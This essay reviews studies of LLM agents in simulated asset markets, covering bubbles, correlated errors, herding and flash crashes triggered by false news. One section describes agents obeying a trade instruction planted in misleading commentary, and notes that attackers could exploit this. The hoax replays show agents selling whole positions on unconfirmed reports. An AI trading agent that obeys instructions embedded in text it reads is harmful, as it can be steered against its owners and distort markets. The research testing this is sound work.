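Three of the five researchers behind the 2026 study had already tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a similar market in March and April 2024. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, compared two price rules, here without their small random term:

positive feedback: price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

negative feedback: price = (123 − average forecast) / 1.05

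In this market, agents forecast the price for the current round. If they forecast 70 on average, the price is about 69.5 under the first rule and 50.5 under the second. If they forecast 60 on average, the price is 60 under both rules. The second rule, negative feedback, is typical of farm produce, because farmers who expect a high price grow more, which lowers the price.

With negative feedback, people's prices usually settled near 60 within ten rounds. GPT-4's took 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5's about 25. With positive feedback, GPT-4's prices quickly settled slightly above 60, whereas GPT-3.5's rose and fell in large, slow waves. GPT-4's prices settled only if each agent could see at least its last three replies.

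Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also estimated how much each forecast followed the latest price change. People added 0.67 of that change to their forecasts under positive feedback and nothing under negative feedback. Both models also followed trends only under positive feedback, though the agents differed less from each other than people did. The instructions described the market, and prices under negative feedback tended to zigzag, leaving few trends to follow, so this result does not prove that the models worked out which kind of market they were in.

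One GPT-3.5 bubble ended in round 39 because an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it wrote that it expected the price to go up further. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower number to randomness in the model's output. A single stray forecast can therefore reverse a price trend, and the agent may not mention it in its written reasons.

### Bubbles, biased forecasts and steady prices

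Saxena and colleagues first ran each of the 15 models 6 to 20 times in markets of its own. In the table, biased forecasters are agents that failed the stricter bias test described earlier.

| Forecasters | Average price | Average highest price | Runs with a bubble | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 430 | 913 | 100% | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 425 | 954 | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 255 | 919 | 100% | 75% |
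| People | 204 | 790 | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 187 | 428 | 40% | 40% |
| o3 | 145 | 810 | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76 | 95 | 0% | 100% |
| OLMO-Instruct | 68 | 77 | 0% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 65 | 78 | 0% | 98% |
| R1-Qwen | 65 | 73 | 0% | 79% |
| R1-Llama | 61 | 67 | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 66 | 0% | 81% |
| Gemma | 58 | 61 | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 61 | 61 | 0% | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60 | 60 | 0% | 3% |
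| Gemini-3-Flash | 60 | 60 | 0% | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles. Seven formed none, but at least 79% of their agents made biased forecasts. The other three stayed at or very near 60, and Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time.

The bias test does not measure how much an error matters, because a small, constant error is easier to detect than a large one in a market where prices swing by hundreds. A quarter of GPT-5 Mini's agents failed the test in markets where the price hardly moved, while most of o3's agents passed it in markets that always had a bubble.

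To explain why some models form bubbles, Saxena and colleagues point to how strongly agents extrapolate. Bao and colleagues describe a simple rule for this:

forecast = last price + strength × last price change

Suppose the price has just risen from 62 to 64. If agents extrapolate with a strength of 0.4, they forecast 64.80, the next price is 64.57, and the rise soon dies out. With a strength of 1.3, they forecast 66.60, the next price is 66.29, and the following rises are larger still, at 2.53 and 2.71. Rises start to grow instead of dying out when the strength exceeds about 1. Two groups of agents can therefore both extrapolate, as most of Ouyang and Sui's agents probably did, but one group can produce a calm market and the other a bubble.

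Saxena and colleagues measured this tendency with a single-agent probe. They gave every model the same six prices, rising from 53.65 to 67.47, and asked for a forecast two rounds ahead. Continuing the last rise in a straight line gives about 75. They also rated each model's general ability from its scores on three tests of mathematics and science. Bubbles came mainly from models of moderate ability that forecast high numbers in the probe. The weaker models didn't extrapolate strongly enough to cause them, and the strongest calculated the value of 60 and kept to it.

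So tests of single agents can predict something about a market of identical agents. But the researchers defined "middling ability" after seeing which models formed bubbles, and with only 15 models it is easy to find a range that fits. The range would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the results of new models.

An experiment with Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, gives better evidence about cause, because users can switch off the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off, although 90% of the agents in those 40 runs still made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues then left reasoning off but told the agents to look for accelerating trends, and bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs.

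For this model, more thinking led to worse prices, probably because it helped agents fit steeper curves to past prices. The strongest models in the study also reason before they answer, but their prices stayed at 60. The effect of reasoning seems to depend on whether agents use it to work from the dividend and the interest rate or only to describe the trend better.

### Rational and speculative bubbles

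In a rational bubble, the excess of price over value grows by exactly 5% a round and every forecast is correct. Faster growth means that forecasts were wrong, because the price formula implies that the average forecast for the next round is always 5% further above value than the current price is. If value is 60 and the price is 70, the average forecast must have been 70.50. If the next price is 73, that forecast was too low. A bubble whose excess keeps growing by more than 5% a round therefore requires agents to keep underestimating the next price, which violates rational expectations. Saxena and colleagues call this a speculative bubble.

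Their test measures how much the natural logarithm of the excess changes from one round to the next. In a rational bubble the change is always ln 1.05, or about 0.049. They count a bubble as speculative if the average change is significantly larger. They stop measuring when the rise first slows, so that the limit of 1,000 has less influence on the result.

In the human experiment, Bao and colleagues calculate that the excess grew by between 25% and 105% a round. Hüsler and colleagues add that in three groups the growth rate increased as the price rose. Among the LLMs, all the bubbles of o3-mini and Qwen3-32B were speculative by this test, as were 95% of Qwen3-14B's and 71% of OLMO-Think's.

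The figure for o3 was only 17%, and Saxena and colleagues say that its bubbles are generally not speculative. But that doesn't make them rational, because its first bubbles took about eight rounds to peak, and an excess that grows by 5% a round increases by less than half in that time. That is too little to raise an ordinary opening price to more than 300. More likely, o3's prices rose too unevenly, over too few rounds, for the test to give a clear result.

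The same problem affects one of the human groups. Hommes and colleagues considered its bubble compatible with a rational one. Bao and colleagues later calculated that the bubble's excess had more than doubled each round on average, but that growth rate was only just significantly different from 5%.

### Fifty runs of one mixed market

Of the 15 models, only Qwen3-32B formed bubbles in some of its own markets but not others. Saxena and colleagues then put six models with consistent records into one market. In their own markets, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles, R1-Llama and Gemma had never formed bubbles but had made biased forecasts, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had stayed at or near 60.

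They ran this market 50 times with the same models and instructions, and 26 runs had a bubble. In 15 of the bubble runs, the price was volatile mainly in the first half, in 6 mainly in the second half, and in 5 throughout. Of the 24 runs without a bubble, 15 stayed calm and 9 fluctuated. With only 50 runs, the true rate of bubbles could be anywhere from about 38% to 66%.

A majority vote among the six models would have predicted no bubble. This prediction fails because the models don't keep to the forecasts they make in their own markets. If GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had forecast 60 throughout, the price could not have exceeded about 657, even if the other four had forecast 1,000 (the paper puts this limit at 654.5). Actual prices went well above that, so at least one of the two must have forecast more than 60.

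Markets with human participants also vary under identical conditions. Anufriev and Hommes describe seven groups that faced the same rules. In some groups the price settled near value, in some it kept swinging, and in others the swings gradually died down.

They explain this with a heuristic switching model, in which forecasters choose among a few simple rules. One rule might continue the latest trend, while another moves the previous forecast partway towards the latest price. Rules that have recently predicted well gain users, though some people stay with their old rule for a while.

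The popularity of a rule then affects how well it works. If most people start with cautious forecasts, the price stays stable and cautious forecasts are accurate, so people keep making them. If most start by following a trend, the trend continues and trend-following becomes accurate instead. A small difference in the opening rounds can determine which outcome occurs.

This could explain the 50 runs, though Saxena and colleagues did not test it by changing the opening forecasts. It explains the late bubbles less well, because the cautious rules should have been well established by round 25. Randomness in the model's output may have started those. The main runs used a high temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. At lower temperatures, bubbles formed in 18 of 37 runs, but none began late. If late bubbles were as common at these temperatures as in the main runs, the chance of seeing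 none would be less than 1%.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that mixing models can make a market unpredictable. Mixing is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, because Qwen3-32B's results varied without it, and markets of five Qwen3-14B agents and one other model formed a bubble every time. The two unpredictable markets may both have a near balance between agents that follow trends and agents that stay near value. Researchers could check this by replacing one model at a time and measuring how the share of runs with bubbles changes.

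### Leaving value to follow the others

To study adaptation more closely, Saxena and colleagues placed one GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend when the price moved away from that value.

To see why, suppose five agents forecast 200 in every round, and the sixth also never changes its forecast. The table shows what happens for four values of the sixth agent's forecast.

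| Sixth forecast | Price | Sixth agent's error | Sixth agent's points | Points for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 171 | 111 | 0 | 0 |
| 130 | 182 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 192 | 192 | Almost 0 | 1,300 | 0 |
| 200 | 193 | 7 (just under) | 121 | 121 |

An agent that forecasts 60 is right about the share's value but earns nothing. If it forecasts 200 it earns a little, and if it forecasts 192 it earns the maximum, because it has allowed for its own small effect on the price. Both of these higher forecasts move the price more than 20 further from value. In De Long and colleagues' theory, well-informed speculators push up the price by buying ahead of trend followers, whereas here a well-informed agent pushes it up just by forecasting accurately.

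The agent that keeps forecasting 60 is a fundamentalist, but it does not have rational expectations, because it ignores what the others will do. The rational forecast is 60 only if the others forecast 60 too. All six would then earn 1,300 points a round, but no agent can make that happen alone. One of Bao and colleagues' participants, in a group of 24, tried to end a bubble by forecasting zero. Replacing a forecast of 200 with zero lowers the price by only 8 in a group of that size, compared with about 32 in a group of six.

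People also give up on the correct value. Another participant in the same study worked out that the share was worth 60 and forecast that price for the first two rounds. When the market price turned out lower, she cut her forecasts and later began to follow trends.

The two models adapted differently, with different effects on the market.

| Market | Sixth agent's points per round | Qwen3-14B's points per round | Rounds from start to peak | Rounds from peak to half |
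|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Five, with Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Five, with GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

GPT-5 Mini first blended the fundamental value with the trend and only later relied on the trend alone. A blended forecast, such as the 130 in the previous table, holds the price down somewhat but is still too far from the price to earn anything. This fits the results, in which GPT-5 Mini's bubbles took longer to form and it earned less than the trend followers around it.

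Gemini-3-Flash quickly moved on to estimating what the other agents would forecast, then worked out the price those forecasts would produce. It earned more than either the Qwen3-14B agents or GPT-5 Mini.

Only the model that adapted thoroughly therefore gained much from adapting. GPT-5 Mini probably still earned more than it would have by always forecasting 60, because that forecast earns points only while the price is between 53 and 67. Saxena and colleagues did not run a market with an agent that always forecast 60, which would have shown how much each model gained by switching.

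They conclude that Gemini-3-Flash made the market more volatile and GPT-5 Mini made it less so. The averages support the claim about GPT-5 Mini better, since the price took nearly three rounds longer to reach its peak with that model. With Gemini-3-Flash, the price rose only slightly faster than with six Qwen3-14B agents, and the main change was a quicker crash. A quicker crash makes the market more volatile, but it also shortens the time that the share stays far above its value. An agent that anticipates others can help end a bubble as well as build it, so whether Gemini-3-Flash harmed this market depends on whether one cares more about sudden price changes or lasting mispricing.

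### Models that recognised the experiment

Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula in its written reasons, although the formula was not in its instructions. It had probably learned the formula in training, because descriptions of the 2008 experiment have been public for years. Researchers call this data leakage, and it gave the model an advantage that complicates the comparison.

Saxena and colleagues checked for leakage by showing each model the instructions and asking which experiment they came from. Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 named the paper and its authors. These four and Gemini-2.5-Flash could state the main finding. None of the models knew how high the bubbles had gone. They usually guessed between 100 and 300, but the true answer was close to 1,000. The other ten models, including Qwen3-14B, showed no sign of knowing the experiment.

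Saxena and colleagues argue that leakage does not drive their main results, partly because no model reproduced the human prices exactly. This argument is fairly convincing for the models that formed bubbles. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results, with no sign that they were in its training data, though its bubbles rose faster and burst more slowly than people's.

The argument is weaker for the models that stayed at 60. Accounts of this experiment include the correct value, 60, and the fact that people who strayed from it earned very little. A model trained on those accounts could use them to avoid a bubble, and its prices would then look nothing like the human ones. All three models in the steady group showed some leakage. Leakage can't be the whole explanation, since o3 recognised the experiment and still formed a bubble every time, but the steady prices may overstate how well these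 models would value an unfamiliar share.

Two changes to the experiment would help settle this. Changing the wording, dividend and interest rate would show whether the steady models still find the right value. Giving every agent the price formula would show how much of Gemini-3-Flash's lead came from knowing it.

### Forecasts without orders

The agents place no orders, but the formula assumes that a computer trades for each pension fund according to

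shares wanted = (forecast + 3 − 1.05 × price) / caution

where "caution" stands for the fund's dislike of risk multiplied by how risky the share is. A negative answer means that the fund sells short. The market price is the one at which the funds' purchases and sales cancel out. Nothing limits short selling.

In the example with five forecasts of 200 and one of 60, the price is 171. The fundamentalist's fund sells short five times as many shares as each of the other funds buys. If the price stays at 171, then for each share sold short the fund earns about 8.56 a round in interest on the proceeds and pays 3 in dividends, a profit of 5.56. The other five funds lose that amount on every share they hold. The fundamentalist earns no points for its forecast, even though its fund is the only one that makes money.

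The points do have an economic basis, however. Bao and colleagues note that rewarding small squared errors is equivalent to rewarding trading profit minus a charge for risk. The fundamentalist's fund takes by far the largest risk. If the price rose by 20 before it fell, that fund would lose more than 14 on each share it had sold short. But an agent that cared only about profit and could survive such losses would have less reason to give up its forecast of 60.

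Bao and colleagues report that in a related experiment from 2017, participants chose how much to trade and earned money from their trading profits, and bubbles formed even more easily. Removing the orders therefore does not seem to cause the bubbles when the participants are people. This result doesn't show how Gemini-3-Flash would trade, because a trader that anticipates the others can sell before a crash as well as buy before a rise.

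## More capable models, more similar errors and the effect on prices

Individual errors have little effect on a price when they cancel out. If one agent buys six shares too many and another buys six too few, total demand is the same as if both had been right. Ross and colleagues argue that more capable LLMs behave more alike, so their errors cancel less. A market could then become riskier as each of its agents improves, which they call the capability paradox.

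### Splitting a trade in two

Ross and colleagues divide each agent's trade into a corrective part, which responds to mispricing, and a remainder:

trade = λ × (fundamental value − price) + remainder

Purchases count as positive and sales as negative. The coefficient λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to a model's trades in many situations, so it measures how many more shares the model buys for each extra dollar of underpricing. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, and λ is 1.5, the corrective part of the trade is a purchase of 30 shares. If the agent buys 36, the remainder is 6.

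The remainder contains everything that the gap between value and price does not explain, such as a reaction to news or a shortage of cash, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. But a remainder that all agents share can hold the price away from value. For example, if a trend leads every agent to buy 6 extra shares each round, the price rises until it is $4 above value, where the corrective part of each agent's order is a sale of 6 shares, which offsets the extra buying.

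The method misses any shared bias that is the same in every situation, because the constant in the fitted line absorbs it. If every model always bought six shares too many, the bias would not appear in their remainders. Such biases may matter in practice, since *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that separate LLM trading signals made correlated errors on live calls, and that the shared error was optimistic.

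### What averaging cannot remove

Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remainder and ρ the average correlation between the remainders of two agents. When we add up the remainders of N agents, the variance of the total contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not depend on N, so adding agents cannot bring the total below it. In tests of seven models, Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

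| Number of models | Variance of the average remainder | If the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express the same idea as a number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

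With an error correlation of 0.48, eight models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.1. Begin and colleagues studied markets in which agents bet on the answers to factual questions. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, had an error correlation of 0.70 and were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%). Markets with up to 40 agents did no better.

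Using different models makes errors less similar, however. Begin and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per model in each situation, which removes much of the randomness, so most of their 0.021 is the model's consistent response. Copies of one model facing the same situation would share that response, and their floor would be close to 0.021. Using many different models would roughly halve that floor.

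### Which models behave alike

Ross and colleagues varied the mispricing, recent price changes, volatility and analysts' views across their 64 situations. They removed the corrective part from each model's trades and correlated what was left for all 21 pairs of models. They measured capability with scores from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better.

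Pairs with higher average capability had more similar remainders, and the relationship was statistically strong with both the exam (t = 4.88) and the votes (t = 3.94). Whether the two models came from the same provider had no significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

The evidence is weaker than these statistics suggest. Each model belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so a single weak model with erratic answers would lower six correlations, all in pairs with low average capability. The two measures of capability also rank the models differently. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano has the second-lowest exam score among the models the paper lists, but the third-highest score from votes.

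The result about providers rests on only three pairs of models that share one, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, although it says that seven took part. Leaving out any one of the eight gives 21 pairs, three of which share a provider. Sharing a provider is different from sharing a model, so the result does not mean that mixing models is useless.

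*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect in a much larger comparison, which covered 349 models' answers to about 12,000 exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Sharing a company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by about 8. The effect of sharing a company was not significant in a separate test with only 20 models, but a sample that small can easily miss it.

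Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. This supports the claim about capability, but the exams may explain part of the pattern, because accurate models miss mainly the hardest questions, and those may have one especially plausible wrong answer.

In the trading situations, it is less clear that the similarity consists of errors. Every model saw the same price trend and analysts' views, and Ross and colleagues removed only the response to mispricing. So if two models both reacted sensibly to an analyst's warning, what remained of their responses would be correlated. A more capable model may also interpret a situation more consistently, and less random variation raises its correlation with other models.

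Ross and colleagues do not establish what causes the similarity. Begin and colleagues tested one possible cause, preference optimisation, a training step that makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. They compared versions of the same model before and after this step. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the step raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, but it also raised the error correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. The questions were about common misconceptions, however, which may have inflated the correlations.

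### Prices when the information is sound

Ross and colleagues tested the effect on prices by running a simulated market for 100 rounds. The fundamental value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. They began with noise traders, whose random orders carry no information, and replaced a growing proportion of them with LLM agents. All the LLM agents in a run used the same model. Each agent saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the fundamental value, so it did not have to work out what the share was worth.

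Prices came closer to value as the share of LLM agents rose. The table shows the tracking error, the average distance between price and value, when every trader except the market maker was an LLM agent.

| Model | Exam score | λ | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 1.15 | 2.10 |

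Sonnet was the most capable of the three models and left the largest error, which Ross and colleagues attribute to its smaller trades. Under their price formula, the fraction of the gap that corrective trades close each round equals the price impact times λ, so the total error after a jump in value should be inversely proportional to λ. This predicts an error 31% larger for Sonnet than for Gemini, but the actual figure was 58%. Smaller trades therefore explain much of the difference between the two models, but probably not all of it.

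Noise traders are also easy to beat. They ignore value, so almost any agent that buys when a share is cheap and sells when it is expensive will improve the price. The experiment does not test the variance floor either, because it changed the proportion of LLM agents, not the population size. Ross and colleagues name population size as something still to test.

In a later set of runs, replacing noise traders in the same way made the price more volatile even when the agents had sound information. This is not necessarily a fault. If an asset's value rises from 100 to 120, a price that promptly follows is more volatile than one that stays at 100, but also more accurate.

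### Prices when every agent reads the same false claim

Those later runs added eight pieces of commentary to every agent's prompt in every round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. Prices still tracked value better than with noise traders alone. In the misleading version, all eight comments said the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on the lower estimate.

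With the misleading commentary, the tracking error rose steeply with the share of LLM agents. When LLM agents had replaced all the noise traders, it reached five to seven times the baseline, which Ross and colleagues describe as the market with noise traders alone. They also measured the share of orders that pushed the price towards value, which fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet with misleading commentary.

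Ross and colleagues see this as a case where correlated reasoning becomes a danger instead of a benefit. But the text contained an instruction, so the agents may simply have obeyed it. An agent that fully accepted the commentary would treat a displayed value of 100 as about 77 to 80, and 120 as about 92 to 96. If the price followed these estimates throughout, it would differ from fundamental value by 21 to 24 on average.

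Obedience would also explain why roughly half of the orders were in the right direction. Once the price reaches the lower estimate, obedient agents sell when it rises slightly above that estimate and buy when it falls slightly below. The share is still worth more than its price, so every purchase counts as correct and every sale as wrong. Agents that consistently follow the commentary can therefore score about 50%.

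The size of the tracking error is harder to explain. If the price started at 100 and never moved, the average error would be 10, and random orders should do no better in the long run. An error five to seven times as large would put the price far below even the commentary's estimate. If the baseline were instead a market of LLM agents with sound information, the error would be roughly 7 to 15, which would mean the agents only partly followed the commentary.

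Obeying an instruction inside a news item is a serious weakness that attackers could exploit in a trading agent, but it differs from reasoning to the same wrong conclusion as other agents. To separate the two, researchers could present the same false claim without telling agents to trade on it. They could also tell half of the agents that the value is too high and the other half that it is too low. If the errors then cancelled, the main cause would be the shared text rather than a tendency of the models to err in the same direction.

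LLMs can follow an opinion without being told to. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 18 models long analyst reports on companies and asked for the models' own investment ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the analyst in 87.4% of cases when the report did not state the analyst's rating, and in 94.6% when it did. Including the rating, a single sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), removed more than half of the disagreements. The models also tended to follow false ratings that Hu and Zhao had inserted.

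When the models saw these ratings, their own ratings matched later share performance about 33% of the time, roughly what guessing among three options would achieve. Hu and Zhao found that models of all sizes were susceptible to the ratings, which doesn't clearly support the idea that more capable models are more susceptible. But if many agents read the same report, it would push their orders in the same direction.

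### Does capability make a market riskier?

The variance floor is ρσ², where ρ is the correlation and σ² is the variance of each remainder. Capability can change both. Suppose better models raise the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 but cut the variance of each remainder from 0.030 to 0.012. The floor then falls from 0.009 to about 0.007, even though the models behave more alike. Ross and colleagues recognise that the outcome depends on which change is larger. They report that correlation rises with capability, but they don't report that the floor rises.

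The market runs do not fill this gap because each used copies of one model, so similarity between different models played no part. The most capable model had the largest error with sound information and the fewest correct orders with misleading commentary. But even if capability made no difference, three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. Sonnet's volatility also differed less between neutral and misleading commentary than the other models' did.

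Ross and colleagues ran each condition only five times in the first experiment and three times in the second, which adds to the uncertainty. That may be enough to detect a fivefold increase in error, but it is very few runs for ranking models. The experiments show convincingly that false information can harm a market when all its agents accept it, but not that the harm grows with the models' capability.

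*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives a theoretical example of a better tool producing worse collective results. It studies algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm that is available to both.

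For example, suppose one of three applicants is excellent and the other two are equally poor. The algorithm ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 18% and third 22%. Each firm's own recruiter ranks them first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. If both firms use the algorithm, the excellent applicant gets a job only when the shared ranking puts them in the top two, which happens 78% of the time.

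If both firms use their own recruiters, the first firm hires the excellent applicant half of the time. When it misses them, the second firm, ranking independently, hires them 62.5% of the time, so one of the two firms hires them about 81% of the time. The firms together would therefore do better without the algorithm, but each firm improves its own chances by using it, whatever the other does. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions, without any unexpected shock.

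The harm from similar errors depends on losing a useful second opinion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that one shared algorithm could combine all the information that separate algorithms would have used, and so be at least as accurate as those algorithms together. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

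Agreement also has different effects in hiring and in share markets. Firms compete for one applicant, so a second firm gains nothing by reaching the same correct conclusion as the first. When traders correctly agree that a share is underpriced, their combined purchases help to correct the price. Shared behaviour is harmful when it pushes the price away from the share's value, and we cannot use the hiring model to estimate how often LLM agents cause this.

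### Do LLM agents follow the crowd?

Agents can also trade alike by copying each other. Hansen and Lee define herding as ignoring one's own information to follow the market, and set aside the separate question of many traders using the same model. They mainly compare four LLMs from 2024 and early 2025 with 32 finance professionals in a 2009 experiment.

The asset in this experiment is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier trades. In one version, everyone knows that news has changed the asset's value. In another, there is an 85% chance that nothing has happened and the asset is still worth 50. Traders with a hint know that there has been news, but the market maker does not, so it adjusts the price slowly.

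| Decisions | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint, news certain | 46% | 61% |
| Followed the hint, news uncertain | 51% | 97% |
| Herded, news certain | About 5% | 0% |
| Herded, news uncertain | About 6% | 0% |

The gap in herding between LLMs and the professionals is small because both rarely herded. People differed more from LLMs in how often they refused to trade, regardless of the hint. They did so in 12% of decisions in the first version and 17% in the second.

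Avoiding the crowd was sometimes a mistake. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that it would sell on a bad hint because the asset would then be worth only 30. But under the rules of the experiment, each purchase multiplied the odds of a value of 100 by about 2.26. Three more purchases than sales made those odds about 11.5 to 1, and a bad hint reduced them only to about 5 to 1. Even with a bad hint, the asset was worth about 83, well above its price, so the agent should have bought.

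The agent had based its estimate on the hint alone. When the news was uncertain, herding was the most profitable choice in 37% of the LLMs' decisions, but they never chose it. When Hansen and Lee told the agents in which situations herding was profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15.

Improving each agent had a mixed effect on the price. Hansen and Lee used the observed decisions to simulate markets of 100 rounds. The typical pricing error disappeared faster with the guided agents than with the original ones, but the average error never reached zero because in a few runs the first hints were wrong and everyone followed them. In the worst run the error was almost 100, the largest possible, even though each trader made the best decision given what it knew.

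Agents that ignore each other can also make the same mistake. When Hansen and Lee used red for good hints and green for bad ones, the share of decisions that followed the hint fell to 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed every decision, buying on bad hints and selling on good ones. A market of its copies would have traded in the wrong direction without any herding. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected, so in this case the more capable model was less prone to a shared error.

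Discussing Hansen and Lee's paper at a conference, the economist Haoyang Liu asked what private information would mean for an AI trader outside the laboratory, since almost everything it reads is public. Agents without private information may trade alike even if each acts on what it knows. Hansen and Lee note that traders who use LLMs to interpret news may receive more similar signals, which would make their trades more alike.

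Low herding in the laboratory is compatible with the strong influence of analyst ratings that Hu and Zhao found, because agents can be influenced by reading the same text without copying other traders. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, note that researchers have studied the wider risks to markets almost entirely in simulation. They also report that in April 2026 the Bank of England described plans to simulate AI agents herding under stress.

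Mixing models offers limited protection when the agents share their information. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a false headline still crashed most simulated markets whose agents ran on three different models.

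## Crashes when many agents sell at the same moment

Traders often sell when bad news arrives or when a loss reaches a limit. For one small trader, this is ordinary risk control and costs little. When hundreds of traders do it within a few minutes, they can push the price far below the share's value and sell most of their shares at those low prices. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena recorded how three LLMs traded in fixed situations, then simulated a market in which up to 800 agents followed the recorded decisions.

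### One seller and four hundred

The simulated share is always worth $100, and the market runs for an hour in one-second steps. The price follows a net-order formula like that of Ross and colleagues. In calm conditions, each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

An agent that sells its whole position of 300 shares therefore lowers the price by 300 × 0.0004 = $0.12. The value traders' purchases close 3.2% of the remaining gap each second, so the price recovers half of the drop in about 21 seconds. Suppose an agent has just read bad news that, if true, would make the share worth only $92. Selling costs the agent at most 12 cents a share, so it is the better choice if the news has more than a 1.5% chance of being true.

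Now suppose that 400 agents, with 120,000 shares between them, all sell within four minutes. A new order arrives every 0.6 seconds on average, long before the value traders have absorbed the previous one. The price falls until they buy as fast as the agents sell:

fall in price = shares sold per second / 80

At 500 shares a second, this gives a fall of $6.25. The simulated fall after a false news report was larger, at about 9.6%, partly because the price impact rises up to fivefold when the price is volatile. A single seller who spread 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. Selling the same number in bursts over four minutes lowered it nearly four times as much.

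A lone seller would lose at most $36 on a position worth $30,000, but with 400 agents, their owners lost an average of 5.2%, or about $1,560 each.

### What the models did on their own

Wang and Saxena tested gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash, which are weaker than the best models now available. They showed each model 108 market situations, three times each. Each situation gave recent prices and the agent's profit or loss, and half also included one unsourced report of serious trouble at the company. None of the situations stated what the share was worth.

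With the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every situation and Luna sold in 77% of them. Nearly every sale covered the whole position. Without it, the models differed more. Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of the cases where the price had dropped 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold at a loss too, but it often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares.

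Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything in response to a fake press release. On two of the other hoaxes, Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually writing that the item needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when given the original text of a well-known hoax from 2013, but in 96% when one name was different. It probably recognised the original from its training data, and such recognition would not protect it against a new hoax.

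The crashes that follow a false report are therefore partly due to poor decisions by individual agents. Testing one agent is enough to show that it will sell everything on an unconfirmed report, but how far the price then falls depends on how many others sell and how quickly.

### How many agents it takes

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall in price to at least 5% below value. After a false report, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs, 150 agents in 30%, and 200 agents in 92%. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents followed.

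By the formula above, 200 agents selling within four minutes should lower the price by only about $3.10. The rising price impact accounts for much of the difference. When Wang and Saxena kept the impact constant, 200 agents never caused a crash, though 400 still always did.

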